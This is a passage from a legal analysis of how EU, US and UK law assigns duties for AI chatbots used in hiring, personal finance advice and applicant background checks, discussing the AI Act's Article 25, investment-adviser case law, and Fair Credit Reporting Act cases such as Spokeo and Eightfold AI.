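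The Omnibus also divides supervision. If the same company made the chatbot and its model, the Commission's AI Office supervises that company, while a national authority supervises the employer. A national authority that suspects the company is marketing the chatbot for recruitment can ask the AI Office to investigate, and the AI Office has up to four months to say whether it will.

### The dates after the Digital Omnibus

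Most of these duties do not apply yet. The Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products covered by Annex I to 2 August 2028. Article 25 is among the postponed rules, so an employer that uses a chatbot to rank applicants in December 2026 does not yet become a provider. It does break the chatbot's terms, and data protection and discrimination law already apply to the ranking. The duties on model makers have applied since August 2025.

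Lawmakers attributed the delay to technical standards and national authorities not being ready on time. A provider that follows an official harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding rules. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, according to European Parliament Research.

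The Act applies to high-risk systems already on the market or in use before December 2027 only if their design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. An employer that sets up its ranking process earlier in 2027 might therefore be exempt for a time. A chatbot company would probably end that exemption by replacing the underlying model, which such companies do often.

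### Should whoever chooses the use carry the duties?

The case for Article 25 is that the risk in the example comes from the employer's decision. The employer, unlike the chatbot company, knows what the job requires, who has applied and how much weight the ranking will carry. The company's other customers are translating letters and debugging code, and if it had to prepare for every use on the list, it would pass the cost on to all of them or withdraw the product. Schnurr warns against turning high-risk duties into general requirements for anyone who supplies AI components, and the Act's risk-based design supports that concern.

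The main objection is that the employer often cannot test what it has chosen. It did not train the model, cannot inspect the training data and may not learn when the company changes the system. It can still submit pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name, sex or age and compare the rankings, or check whether the same CV gets a different place on a second run. Such tests can reveal a bias, but they do not explain it, and they are out of date once the model changes. Agents that combine several models and consult outside websites are harder still to test. Schnurr notes that the operator of a web service may not know that a high-risk system is using it, and that several models together can behave in ways that none of them does alone.

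Article 25(2) resolves this objection for employers whose supplier has not ruled out high-risk use, because it requires the supplier to provide roughly the documentation and technical access a tester needs. A supplier that has ruled out high-risk use is exempt. The exemption is fair to the supplier, which never agreed to take part in recruitment, and less harsh on the employer than it looks, because the employer can buy a tool sold for recruitment, whose provider must carry out the assessment. For the employer in the example, Article 25 then works much like a ban on using the chatbot for hiring, which the terms already prohibit.

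The applicants are protected only if someone enforces that result. They may not know that a chatbot ranked them, and a national authority would have to find the practice inside one firm among thousands. The chatbot company is better placed to notice the practice because it runs the service and can study how customers use it. The Council's 2022 text would have required a provider that detected misuse to take measures against it. Article 25 has no equivalent, so a company that consistently excludes recruitment in its materials has little reason under the Act to find out whether its customers comply.

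## AI investment guidance and the legal definition of advice

Financial regulation depends mainly on what a company does for a customer and how it presents that service, whereas device law starts with the maker's intended purpose. A company that tells a particular person which shares to buy can be an investment adviser even if it built its software to write emails. Companies that want to stay outside these rules usually say they offer education or information, "not financial advice". This wording has some legal weight because several countries include presentation in their test, but regulators and courts compare it with what the customer received.

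### What chatbots offer in personal finance

More than 200 million people a month ask ChatGPT about budgeting, investments and other money matters, according to OpenAI's *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026). In May, OpenAI began letting American Pro subscribers connect their accounts at more than 12,000 financial institutions through Plaid, a company that links bank accounts to apps. In June, it extended this to subscribers on the cheaper Plus plan. Once connected, ChatGPT can access balances, transactions, investments and debts, but it cannot change the accounts.

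OpenAI published a sample conversation about saving more money. Without access to the user's accounts, ChatGPT suggests cutting takeout from five times a week to twice. With access, it uses three months of spending data and the user's $110,000 salary to recommend a $450 monthly cap on dining and an automatic transfer of $500 a month to savings. This advice is personal, but it is not legally investment advice because it does not concern securities such as shares, bonds and funds. However, the account-access feature also displays the performance of the user's portfolio, and OpenAI lists investment questions among its uses.

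OpenAI adds that ChatGPT "is not a replacement for professional financial advice", but BenefitsPRO (2026) described the feature as a way to give users "personalized financial advice". Its usage policies have a rule on advice that requires a licence, and they also forbid automating high-stakes financial decisions without human review.

Competitors have released similar products. The Next Web reported that Perplexity, an AI search company, added connections to brokerage and bank accounts the day before OpenAI's announcement. By November there was also a Claude Personal Finance, which *Claude Personal Finance vs. ChatGPT Finances* (Chen, 2026) compares with OpenAI's product. Shannon Reid, president of the wealth management firm Osaic, told Cohen (2026), in *Osaic's Shannon Reid warns against sharing bank data with ChatGPT*, that there was "no way" she would give her bank details to an "unregulated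 AI tool". Osaic's advisers compete with such tools, so Reid has an interest in discouraging their use, and it is not clear that the tools are unregulated.

### The newsletter exclusion in American law

The Investment Advisers Act of 1940 requires most investment advisers to register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, or with a state. Advisers owe their clients a fiduciary duty, which means they must act in the client's interest and disclose conflicts. The Act defines an adviser as anyone who, for compensation, is in the business of advising others on the value of securities or whether to buy or sell them, "either directly or through publications or writings". It also covers anyone who regularly issues reports on securities for pay. The definition doesn't require a human to talk to the client, so robo-advisers, which build a portfolio from a customer's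 answers to an online questionnaire, register with the SEC like other advisers.

On its own, this definition would cover the financial press. Congress therefore excluded publishers of newspapers, news magazines and financial periodicals if the publication is "bona fide" and has a "general and regular circulation".

The leading case on that exclusion is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Lowe v. SEC* (1985). Christopher Lowe ran a registered advisory company until 1981, when the SEC revoked its registration because of his criminal convictions, which included misappropriating a client's money. He kept publishing newsletters in which he told paying subscribers which stocks to buy, sell or hold. The main one's subscriber count varied between 3,000 and 19,000. The SEC sued to stop him from publishing without registration.

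The court held that the exclusion covered Lowe's newsletters. It read "bona fide" to mean that a publication contains disinterested commentary rather than promotion by a tout, and "general and regular circulation" to mean that the publisher offers it to the public and does not time issues to market events. A newsletter can recommend specific stocks and still be impersonal if the publisher does not tailor the advice to anyone's portfolio or needs. Publishers are presumed to be outside the Act as long as their communications with subscribers "remain entirely impersonal" and do not develop into an adviser-client relationship.

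In a footnote, the court said the SEC had not established that Lowe had authority over subscribers' funds, could make decisions for their accounts, or had individual dealings with them about investments. The newsletter had advertised a telephone hotline, and the trial judge had forbidden Lowe to give subscribers information by telephone, by individual letter or in person. In the Supreme Court, Lowe did not challenge the ban on a hotline for personalised advice.

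The decision interpreted a statute and did not settle how far the First Amendment's protection of free speech limits the licensing of advisers. Three justices would have decided that question in Lowe's favour.

### Chat rooms, trading software and automatic trades

Yun Soo Oh Park, who called himself Tokyo Joe, sold stock tips online in the late 1990s. He emailed his picks to paying members, who could also ask him questions in a chat room, and by May 1999 he had about 3,800 of them. The SEC accused him of fraud, alleging that he secretly sold the stocks he was telling members to buy. Park argued that he was not an adviser because he gave everyone the same picks.

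In *SEC v. Park* (2000), a federal district court in Illinois refused to dismiss the SEC's case. Park plainly met the basic definition of an adviser, so he needed the publisher's exclusion, but the SEC's allegations, if true, could disqualify him from it. His publication was not disinterested if he was promoting stocks for his own gain, and its circulation was not regular if he timed his messages to move prices. The court also thought that his emails to individual accounts and answers to individual questions might count as personalised advice.

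This was a preliminary ruling on allegations the SEC had yet to prove. The SEC later described it as a holding that the complaint "sufficiently alleged" that Park was an adviser. Park then settled without admitting or denying the allegations, and he and his company had to give up $324,934 in gains and pay $429,696 in penalties, according to Investment Executive's *SEC settles with internet advisor*.

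Kry's *Once in Doubt* (2000), a case note in the Yale Law Journal, called the court's view of personalised advice unjustifiably broad. Kry argued that an email to a distribution list is still a newsletter, and that a publisher who answers a few subscribers' questions resembles an editor replying to letters. Kry worried less about Park than about honest publishers, who could need a government licence to speak if courts stretched "personalised" to catch fraudsters.

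The other main case from 2000 concerned AVCO Financial Corp., which sold a program called Recurrence that used live currency futures prices to generate buy and sell signals. The program cost up to $4,500, depending on the version. AVCO told customers in its advertisements to follow the signals "with no second-guessing". Revenue passed $4 million, and customers who followed the signals lost substantial sums.

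In *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Anthony Vartuli* (2000), a federal appeals court held that AVCO was a commodity trading advisor and should have registered. The court applied the Commodity Exchange Act, not the law on investment advisers. The commodity statute has a narrower exclusion for publishers than investment adviser law does, and it applies only if advice is "solely incidental" to their business. The judges doubted that AVCO's Recurrence software gave personalised advice, because AVCO learned nothing about a user's needs or resources, but the commodity statute does not require advice to be personalised.

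Because AVCO sold Recurrence as an automatic system, and not as "a learning program, or an editorial, or an informational newsletter", the judges treated its signals as commands that users carried out mechanically. They therefore found that requiring AVCO to register did not restrict protected speech. But they accepted that some customers probably used the program only as a source of information, and that its output might then be protected. The trial judge therefore had to narrow an injunction that would also have required AVCO to register before publishing the program as mere commentary. On this reasoning, describing a product as educational helps its maker legally if people use it to learn, but helps very little if the product makes their decisions for them.

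The SEC took a similar approach to a newsletter in 2006. Weiss Research, a Florida publisher, let subscribers authorise brokers to execute its recommendations automatically in their accounts. Every subscriber received the same text, as Lowe's had, but the SEC found that the automatic trading made Weiss Research an unregistered investment adviser. The company settled the administrative case without admitting or denying the findings, so the order records the SEC's position and is not a court precedent. The order fits the Lowe footnote, which treated authority over a subscriber's account as one sign of a real advisory relationship.

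### Is a chatbot's answer an impersonal publication?

A chatbot company can reasonably argue that it is closer to Lowe than to an adviser. It offers the same model to everyone, no employee knows the user, and the answers draw on information anybody could look up. The *Vartuli* judges said that words have the same constitutional protection on a screen as on paper. Kry's concern about licensing also applies, because requiring every tool that can discuss shares to register would restrict much ordinary speech.

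This works for a general question but works badly once the user has described their savings, age and plans, because the answer is then tailored to one person. In defending Park, Kry pointed out that Park had not sent one list of stocks to widowed pensioners and another to technology high-rollers. A chatbot does roughly that whenever it adjusts its suggestions to the user. It is also more like the hotline that Lowe could not run than like his newsletter. Its answers have no regular circulation in any ordinary sense, because each one goes to a single person when that person asks.

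OpenAI advertises connected accounts and saved "financial memories" as a way to make ChatGPT's guidance "more personal and complete", which is hard to reconcile with a claim that the guidance is entirely impersonal.

A company that loses the exclusion is an adviser only if it also receives compensation and is in the business of advising on securities. The SEC's staff have long read "compensation" to include almost any economic benefit, so a subscription could count even if it also pays for many other features. A company whose chatbot mostly writes code and essays might say that investing is a trivial part of its business, but this is harder to argue after it has launched a finance section. The Act also excludes teachers, lawyers, accountants and engineers whose advice is "solely incidental" to their profession. The exclusion for teachers is the closest the Act comes to an exemption for education,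 and a software company would struggle to qualify for it.

The case against chatbots is weakest on whether they have an adviser's relationship with their users. The justices who wrote separately in Lowe thought that government could license a person who takes a client's affairs "personally in hand" and exercises judgment on the client's behalf. Robo-advisers are registered, which suggests that software can have that kind of relationship with a user, but their owners accept the role of adviser and chatbot companies disclaim it. No court appears to have decided the question for a general-purpose chatbot.

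### The European and British tests

In the EU, a company needs authorisation to give investment advice as a business. The directive known as MiFID II defines advice as a *personal recommendation* about transactions in financial instruments, and an accompanying regulation sets out what that means:

- the company makes the recommendation to someone as an investor or potential investor;
- it presents the recommendation as suitable for that person, or bases it on that person's circumstances;
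- it recommends a step such as buying, selling or holding a *particular* financial instrument.

A recommendation that goes exclusively to the public is not personal. The second condition is met if the recommendation is either presented as suitable for the customer or based on their circumstances, and a disclaimer can affect only how it is presented. A company that tells a customer a fund is right for them has presented it as suitable, even if it knows nothing about them. If it used the customer's age and savings to choose the fund, it has considered their circumstances, whatever it says afterwards. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates national regulators, accordingly told supervisors in 2023 that a disclaimer is unlikely to change the nature of a communication that otherwise amounts to advice. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK regulator, takes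 much the same view.

The UK kept the personal recommendation test after leaving the EU, but it applies mainly to firms that the FCA has already authorised. The regulated activity is broader for other businesses, which may not advise an investor on the merits of buying or selling a particular investment, even if they give everyone the same advice. Publications and regularly updated information services are excluded if their principal purpose is neither to give such advice nor to lead people to trade. A general-purpose chatbot might qualify because investing is a small part of what it covers, but it is doubtful that a private conversation is a publication or an information service of the kind the exclusion describes.

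Since April 2026 the UK has also had an intermediate category, called targeted support. An authorised firm with the right permission can group similar customers and give everyone in a group the same ready-made suggestion, which may name a product. A bank could suggest a fund to customers who have kept large sums in cash for years. The firm must have good grounds to think the suggestion suits people in that group, but it does not have to assess each customer's whole situation. The FCA wanted to help the large majority who never pay for advice. In its 2024 survey, only about 9% of British adults had received full financial advice in the previous year.

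An AI company without FCA authorisation cannot use targeted support. A bank could deliver it through a chatbot, but would have to stop the chatbot from refining its suggestion when the customer mentions a mortgage, an illness or a dislike of risk. Otherwise the suggestion would be based on one person's circumstances, and the bank would be giving individual advice, which is subject to fuller rules.

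### Three requests to one chatbot

Suppose someone asks a general-purpose chatbot how index funds work. They then say they are 58, have 300,000 in savings and hope to retire at 65, and ask for a portfolio. Finally, they connect a brokerage account and tell the chatbot to invest the money. The second request has two table rows because the result depends on whether the chatbot names any funds.

| What the chatbot does | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
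|---|---|---|---|
| Explains index funds | Probably impersonal information | Not advice | Not advice |
| Suggests 50% shares and 50% bonds for this person | Probably investment advice | Not advice, as it names no instrument | Not advice, for the same reason |
| Names the funds to buy | Probably investment advice | Investment advice | Investment advice |
| Chooses and places trades | Advice with control of the account | Portfolio management | Managing investments |

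The duties fall on the company that provides the service to the customer. If a bank puts a chatbot in its own app, the bank has the duties, even if someone else built the model. If a person uses ChatGPT directly, OpenAI has them, provided it meets the other conditions, such as the US requirement that an adviser receive compensation.

American and European law treat the second request differently. The American definition covers advice about "investing in … securities" in general, so a split between shares and bonds can count as advice if the chatbot tailors it to the user. In Europe, a company can discuss the user's age, savings and attitude to risk and stay outside the definition as long as it never names a fund. A chatbot company can build this limit into its product, and the limit is easier to check than a disclaimer. But most people who receive a list of percentages will next ask which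 funds to buy. If the chatbot then names one, a regulator would probably consider the conversation as a whole.

In Britain, an unauthorised company could run into legal trouble even with the first request. If the chatbot explains index funds and adds that one particular fund is a good buy, that is advice on the merits of a particular investment, even though the answer doesn't depend on who is asking. A bank that gave the same answer to everyone would not be making a personal recommendation.

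In the last row, whether the product counts as education doesn't matter in any of the three places, because the company is managing money. If the user approves each order first, the company may instead be passing on orders, which generally needs authorisation too. OpenAI's feature doesn't belong in this row because ChatGPT can't change the accounts it reads. An AI agent that operates a web browser is harder to place, since a user might log in to a brokerage site and tell the agent to trade there. The company would then be in a similar position to a chatbot provider whose customer uses the chatbot to rank job applicants, except that the user who chose to trade this way is also the one at risk.

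### How good are the answers?

OpenAI built its own test with more than 50 finance professionals, who graded answers to difficult personal finance tasks. The default model, GPT-5.5 Thinking, scored 79 out of 100, and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 82.5. The score combines accuracy with the experts' view of quality, so a 79 does not mean that 21% of the answers were wrong. The score also does not measure how often a bad answer would have cost someone money, which is what a regulator would most want to know.

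Older models have scored lower in outside tests. In November 2025 the British consumer group Which? published a test of six AI tools on 40 questions about money, law, health, travel and consumer rights. Perplexity came first with 71%, ChatGPT scored 64% and Meta AI came last with 55%. In one question, Which? deliberately gave the yearly limit for an ISA, a tax-free savings account, as £25,000 instead of £20,000. ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot did not correct the error, and a user who followed their answers could have broken the tax rules.

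Fieberg, Hornuf and Streich (2023), in *Using GPT-4 for Financial Advice*, were more positive. They gave GPT-4 a range of investor profiles and found its suggested portfolios comparable to those of a low-cost automated advice service. Suggesting a portfolio is easier than it may appear, because a sensible mix of cheap, diversified funds suits many people. The ISA question required models to use a current fact and correct the user, which they may fail to do even when their general advice is sound.

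In an informal trial for *I asked AI for financial advice on everyday money decisions*, the journalist Caddy (2026) found ChatGPT a surprisingly helpful money coach and thought that this helpfulness was itself a risk. If most answers are good, users have less reason to check for a bad one, and a registered adviser who made the same mistake would at least owe them a duty of care.

### What regulators have said

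In March 2025 ESMA warned investors about relying on publicly available AI tools. It pointed out that no regulator authorises or supervises these tools as advisers, and that their providers have no duty to act in the user's best interest. These points describe how the companies operate, but whether a company needs authorisation depends on the legal test for a personal recommendation, which ESMA did not apply to any product in its warning.

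British authorities have voiced more concern about the gap. The House of Commons Treasury Committee reported in January 2026 that unregulated financial advice from AI tools could mislead consumers. It criticised the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury for a "wait and see" approach, and asked the FCA for guidance by the end of the year on how consumer protection rules apply to AI. In July, PYMNTS's *Nobody Licensed AI to Give Financial Advice* (2026) cited the FCA's finding that more than a quarter of UK consumers trust AI for financial advice, and noted that the tools offer none of the usual protections. A customer of an authorised adviser can complain to an ombudsman and may receive compensation if the firm fails.

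American federal regulators have mostly addressed firms they already supervise. In June 2025 the SEC withdrew a 2023 proposal that would have required brokers and advisers to eliminate conflicts of interest in software that steers investors. That December, FINRA, which oversees US brokers, covered generative AI and AI agents in its annual oversight report and reminded its members that existing rules apply whatever technology they use. FINRA has no authority over a chatbot company that is not a broker.

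New York's financial regulator began examining AI companies themselves in December 2026, when it asked about consumer-facing AI agents, including those from AI developers, according to Insurance Journal's *New York Regulator Wants to Know How AI Is Being Used* (2026). PYMNTS's *New York Regulators Examine the Business Behind AI Financial Advice* (2026) explained that the regulator wants to know who pays when an assistant recommends a credit card or bank account. OpenAI has said it plans to let users apply for a recommended card inside ChatGPT, with the software company Intuit as a partner. Cards and bank accounts are not securities, so payments for recommending them would not affect OpenAI's status under the Advisers Act. If a chatbot company took similar payments for recommending funds, it would have trouble calling its answers disinterested, and the publisher's exclusion would be harder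 to claim even for advice that is the same for everyone.

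## Background-check sites and AI hiring scores: a law that asks about expected use

Since 1970 the Fair Credit Reporting Act has regulated companies that supply lenders, insurers and employers with information about people. It covers information "used or expected to be used" to judge whether someone qualifies for credit, insurance or a job. Under that wording, a company that expects employers to vet applicants with its product should fall under the Act even if it says the product is for finding old friends. The Act is probably the closest thing in American law to a long-running experiment in regulating products by their foreseeable use.

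### What makes a profile a consumer report

The Act regulates "consumer reports", which the U.S. Code's *Definitions; rules of construction* defines. Information is a consumer report if it meets three conditions:

1. A consumer reporting agency communicates it, in writing, orally or in any other way.
2. It bears on a person's credit worthiness, credit standing, credit capacity, character, general reputation, personal characteristics or mode of living.
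3. Someone uses it, expects its use or collected it as a factor in deciding whether the person is eligible for personal credit or insurance, for employment, or for another purpose the Act lists.

Almost any profile of a person meets the condition on content, since even a list of hobbies is information about mode of living. The condition on use is also broad, because the information need only be one factor in the decision, and "employment" includes promotion, reassignment and keeping a job. Under a literal reading, actual use is enough even if the seller did not expect it. The law does not specify whose expectation counts.

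The condition about the agency is narrower. A consumer reporting agency regularly assembles or evaluates information about consumers, for fees or as a nonprofit cooperative, "for the purpose of furnishing consumer reports to third parties". The definitions are circular, because a report must come from an agency and an agency must have the purpose of supplying reports. The seller's purpose therefore still matters in a law that seems to be about use, and companies' best defences rely on it.

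The Act also exempts first-hand information. A former employer who describes its own dealings with an applicant is not supplying a consumer report.

### Accuracy, notice and dispute

Under the U.S. Code, an agency must follow reasonable procedures to assure the "maximum possible accuracy" of its reports. It must show people the information it holds about them when they ask, and investigate anything they dispute. It must check who its customers are and why they want reports. It must also leave out most adverse information more than seven years old, but it can still report criminal convictions.

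Before ordering a report, an employer must tell the applicant in a separate document and get permission. Before rejecting the applicant because of the report, the employer must provide a copy and a description of the applicant's rights, so the applicant has a chance to correct mistakes. The agency may release the report only if the employer certifies that it is following these rules.

These duties are lighter than those of device law in one respect, because no regulator reviews a report or a scoring method before sale. They are still a heavy burden for a business that sells cheap searches to customers it never meets, which is why such businesses tried to disclaim them.

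### Spokeo, Filiquarian and Instant Checkmate

Spokeo collected personal data from hundreds of sources, including social networks, and merged it into profiles showing a person's address, age range, marital status, hobbies, ethnicity and religion. Spokeo stated on its website that it was not a consumer reporting agency and that customers could not use its services for employment screening, according to Hogan Lovells' *FTC Fines Data Broker $800,000 for Marketing Consumer Profiles to Employers*.

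Spokeo's marketing contradicted the disclaimer. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, alleged that from 2008 to 2010 Spokeo sold subscriptions to recruiters and human resources staff and urged them to "Explore Beyond the Resume" (FTC press release). It bought thousands of search keywords related to recruiting and human resources and added a "recruiters" tab to its website. IAPP's *FTC Speaks Through Spokeo* (2012) recounts that in 2010 Spokeo changed its terms to say it was not a consumer reporting agency but did nothing about customers who had already registered.

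The FTC's complaint closely followed the statutory definition. According to the National Law Review, the complaint alleged that the profiles bore on character, reputation and mode of living, and that the sales to recruiters showed they were expected to be used in hiring. It charged Spokeo with failing to check its users' purposes, ensure accuracy and tell users about their own duties. The FTC's *Consent Decree and Order for Civil Penalties, Injunction and Other Relief* (2012) records a further charge of unfair or deceptive practices, for posting endorsements Spokeo wrote itself as though they came from customers. Spokeo paid $800,000 without admitting the allegations, as Mondaq's *Fair Credit Reporting Act Is Applied to Data Broker Selling Personal Information* reported.

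Filiquarian Publishing was a much smaller business. It sold 99-cent phone apps that searched criminal records, and sold nearly 7,000 copies between 2010 and May 2012, according to MediaPost's *Mobile Developer Settles With FTC Over Background-Check App*. One advertisement began "Are you hiring somebody", as quoted in Inside Privacy's *FTC Enters Into Consent Order With Mobile Application Developers*, but a disclaimer said the company was not a consumer reporting agency. The FTC's *Background screening reports and the FCRA* (2013) explains that a company that meets the legal definition is a consumer reporting agency even if it has a disclaimer. Filiquarian agreed to take steps to ensure accuracy, as did a related company that supplied the records and the chief executive of both companies. The settlement became final in April 2013, according to Troutman's *FCRA Alert*.

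In April 2014 Instant Checkmate, a people-search website, agreed to pay $525,000 to settle FTC allegations that it had promoted its reports for screening tenants and employees, despite a disclaimer.

FDA's rule on intended use would probably have produced the same results in these cases. All three firms had promoted the regulated use, so the FTC did not need to rely on expected use alone. All three also settled, so no judge ruled on the disclaimers. The FTC had taken a broader position in February 2012, in warning letters to several makers of background-check apps. The letters said the Act applied if the makers had reason to believe customers were using their reports for hiring, even if the makers disclaimed that use.

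### Companies that stayed outside the Act

A court took a narrower view in *Kidd v. Thomson Reuters* (2019), a decision of the same federal appeals court that had ruled on AVCO's trading software. Thomson Reuters sells CLEAR, a database for investigators in government and business. A job applicant sued after a prospective employer used a CLEAR report about him. Thomson Reuters won, even though the report had actually been used in hiring. The court held that a company is a consumer reporting agency only if it intends the information it supplies to be a consumer report. Thomson Reuters had banned customers from using CLEAR for that purpose in its contracts, reminded them of the ban and acted on violations.

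The company's disclaimer succeeded because the company acted consistently with it. Spokeo's website had a similar disclaimer, but Spokeo had recruited the customers its terms excluded.

LinkedIn stayed outside the Act for a different reason, at least initially. Its Reference Searches feature gave employers the names of people who might have worked with an applicant. In 2015 a federal magistrate judge held that the plaintiffs had not adequately alleged that these lists were consumer reports, but allowed them to amend their complaint. Mintz's *California District Court Holds LinkedIn's Reference Searches* (2015) explained that LinkedIn was protected because an employer still had to contact the people on the list to learn anything about the applicant. The ruling concerned what the product supplied, so it is of little help in judging disclaimers.

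### The withdrawn rule on data brokers

In December 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which shares responsibility for enforcing the Act, proposed a rule to make the seller's intent less important. It would have applied to data brokers, companies that collect and sell personal information. If a buyer used the information to judge someone's eligibility, the information would have counted as "used" for that purpose even if the broker didn't know. It would have counted as "expected to be used" for that purpose if the broker *should* have expected that use. Credit histories, credit scores, debt payments and income would generally have been covered whatever the buyer wanted them for, which is close to a function-based rule.

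The proposal would have made a broker responsible for a customer who lied about their purpose. That would have been harsh on careful brokers, but it would have given every broker a reason to check. The Bureau withdrew the proposal in May 2025, saying that a rule was not necessary or appropriate at that time and that the draft no longer matched its reading of the Act. The statute did not change, so courts still have to decide what "expected" means.

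### Eightfold AI's scores of job applicants

Eightfold AI sells hiring software to more than 100 companies, including Microsoft and PayPal. In January 2026 two job applicants, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, sued the company in California. Their *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act* (2026) argues that Eightfold's "Match Score" is a consumer report.

The score runs from 0 to 5 in half-point steps. The software compares the applicant's skills and past jobs with the vacancy, then calculates features such as seniority, likely future job titles and resemblance to people who have done the job well. A model trained on tens of millions of past applications with known outcomes combines these features into the score, and the employer sees a ranked list. Kistler and Bhaumik say employers typically review only the highly ranked candidates.

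Kistler has about 19 years' experience in product and project management. She applied to PayPal in December 2025 and got no interview. Bhaumik received an automated rejection from Microsoft two days after applying for a job in July 2025. Neither says what score she received, and both describe the data Eightfold held about them only "upon information and belief". They do not have to prove that the score was biased or wrong, because their claim is that Eightfold supplied reports without the certifications and notices the Act requires.

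Everyone agrees that employers use the score in hiring, so Eightfold can do little to contest the expected-use condition. Its defence instead concerns what kind of business it is. Eightfold says it makes software that employers build into their own systems for internal use (MLex, *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case*, 2026). In July it added that it does not compile dossiers from third-party sources or sell reports (MLex, *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case*, 2026). It also told the press that it does not "scrape social media and the like" (quoted in Fisher Phillips, *Job Applicants Sue AI Screening Company for FCRA Violations*).

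The best precedent for this defence is probably *Zabriskie v. Federal National Mortgage Association* (2019), decided by the federal appeals court that covers California. Lenders used software from Fannie Mae, a government-backed mortgage company, to assess borrowers. The court held that Fannie Mae was not a consumer reporting agency because it supplied the software, while the lenders assembled and evaluated the information themselves.

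Eightfold's position depends on where its data comes from. If its software analyses only the applicant's CV and the employer's records, the software closely resembles Fannie Mae's. But Kistler and Bhaumik write that Eightfold, according to its privacy policy, builds candidate profiles with data from LinkedIn, GitHub and Stack Overflow. They also say the company keeps applicants' data and can use it to evaluate other people for other employers. A company that does this gathers information itself, so it is harder to describe as only a toolmaker.

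It is less clear whether training a model on other people's careers counts as assembling or evaluating information on consumers. Kistler and Bhaumik cite 2024 CFPB guidance on hiring scores, which said it could. The CFPB rescinded that guidance in May 2025, as FindLaw noted, eight months before they sued. A court can still adopt the same reading, but it would no longer have the agency's support.

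The rescission may also affect the damages. The proposed class covers applicants across the country, and the Act provides $100 to $1,000 per violation without proof of loss, but only if the violation was wilful. The Supreme Court held in *Safeco v. Burr* (2007) that a company does not wilfully violate the Act if it acts on a mistaken but reasonable reading of it. Eightfold could therefore be a consumer reporting agency and still owe the class little under federal law. The plaintiffs also rely on a California statute that provides at least $10,000 for a violation.

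The case moved to federal court in March, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI removes privacy case to federal court* (2026). The court does not appear to have ruled yet on Eightfold's motion to dismiss. Around September, Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026) still described the suit as a test of whether AI scores make a vendor subject to consumer reporting law.

TechTarget's opinion article *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit* (2026) argues that legislators should settle the matter because the consumer reporting laws are decades old. The Act's age is a weak objection, since the Act's definition doesn't mention any technology and Eightfold accepts that the Act applies to agencies "regardless of the technology they use". A better objection is that the Act's duties don't suit predictions well. An applicant can correct a wrong job title, but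 it is hard to say what would make a score of 3.5 inaccurate or how anyone could dispute it. The Act would still let applicants see the data behind the score, where a correctable error would usually be.

Some states have imposed duties that do not depend on the vendor's status. Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to tell applicants when they use AI in hiring decisions. Colorado will add notice and disclosure duties in January 2027 under a narrower replacement for its original AI law.

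### What shows expectation, and how a seller can police its customers

The strongest evidence of expected use is a seller's effort to find regulated customers, such as Spokeo's keyword purchases. Even without advertising, a customer list full of staffing agencies would be good evidence, as would support emails in which customers ask how to screen applicants. Knowing that some buyer will eventually misuse the product is much weaker evidence, because the publisher of a telephone directory knows that too.

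A seller that wants to stay outside the Act can ask business customers what they do, refuse recruiters, require a reason for each search and close the accounts of customers who break the rules. It can also look for patterns, such as a customer who searches for thirty unrelated people on the day applications for a job close. These measures are practical for an expensive database sold under contract but much harder for a 99-cent app, because its buyers are anonymous. Some of those buyers will also be making hiring decisions, such as parents looking up a nanny.

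Monitoring is legally risky because a company that finds its customers screening people can no longer claim that it did not expect them to. *Kidd* reduces that risk by treating enforcement of a ban on screening as evidence that the company did not intend to supply consumer reports. But the decision sets no standard for how much enforcement is enough, and a company that bans screening without checking for it might still argue that it lacked the necessary intent. The FTC's "reason to believe" standard would deal with such a company better.

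### A chatbot asked about a named applicant

An employer might ask a general-purpose chatbot whether a named applicant is reliable and use the answer in a hiring decision. The answer bears on the applicant's character, so whether it is a consumer report depends on whether the chatbot company is a consumer reporting agency. No court appears to have decided this, so the table is based on the statute and the decisions on Thomson Reuters and Fannie Mae.

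| What the employer does | Who gathers the information | Is the answer a consumer report? |
|---|---|---|
| Pastes in a CV and asks for an assessment | The employer | Probably not, because the chatbot is a tool like Fannie Mae's software |
| Asks the chatbot to search the web for the applicant | The chatbot company's system | Doubtful, unless the company promotes or knowingly serves this use |
| Uses a candidate-research feature sold to recruiters | The chatbot company's system | Probably, whatever the terms say |

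The web search is the hardest case. The chatbot collects scattered facts and writes them up as a profile, much as Spokeo did, and a company with hundreds of millions of users must expect some of them to be employers. But if that expectation were enough to make the company a consumer reporting agency, every search engine would be one too. Courts would probably avoid that result by requiring a purpose to supply consumer reports, as the court did in *Kidd*. Under the EU AI Act, by contrast, the employer may take on a provider's duties if it changes the chatbot's intended purpose to recruitment.

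A chatbot company that did become an agency would struggle to comply. It would need the employer's certification before answering, and it would have to let applicants see and dispute what the chatbot had written about them. It would also need reasonable procedures to prevent invented facts, which language models can produce about people with common names or little online presence. The simplest option would be to refuse questions about named applicants, though an employer could get around that by not saying why it was asking.

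If the company is not an agency, the employer also has no duty under the Act to get the applicant's permission or hand over the report. If the chatbot confuses an applicant with a convicted person of the same name, the applicant could lose the job without learning that the employer had asked the chatbot about them. If the same mistake appeared in an agency's background report, the Act would require the employer to give the applicant a copy before rejecting them.

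## Proposals to regulate by foreseeable use or by function

The Fair Credit Reporting Act is unusual in American law because its coverage can depend on what a seller expects its customers to do. European product law has applied a similar test since 1985, though mostly after somebody has been hurt. Newer European rules extend it to software. Some reformers want regulators to consider likely use, or what a product can do, before it goes on sale.

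### Liability for what users foreseeably do

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even if they were not negligent. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it covers products that reach the market or enter service after that date. It treats software as a product, including software used online, and its preamble counts the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. The maker of a defective component can also be liable, which might include the company that developed the underlying model.

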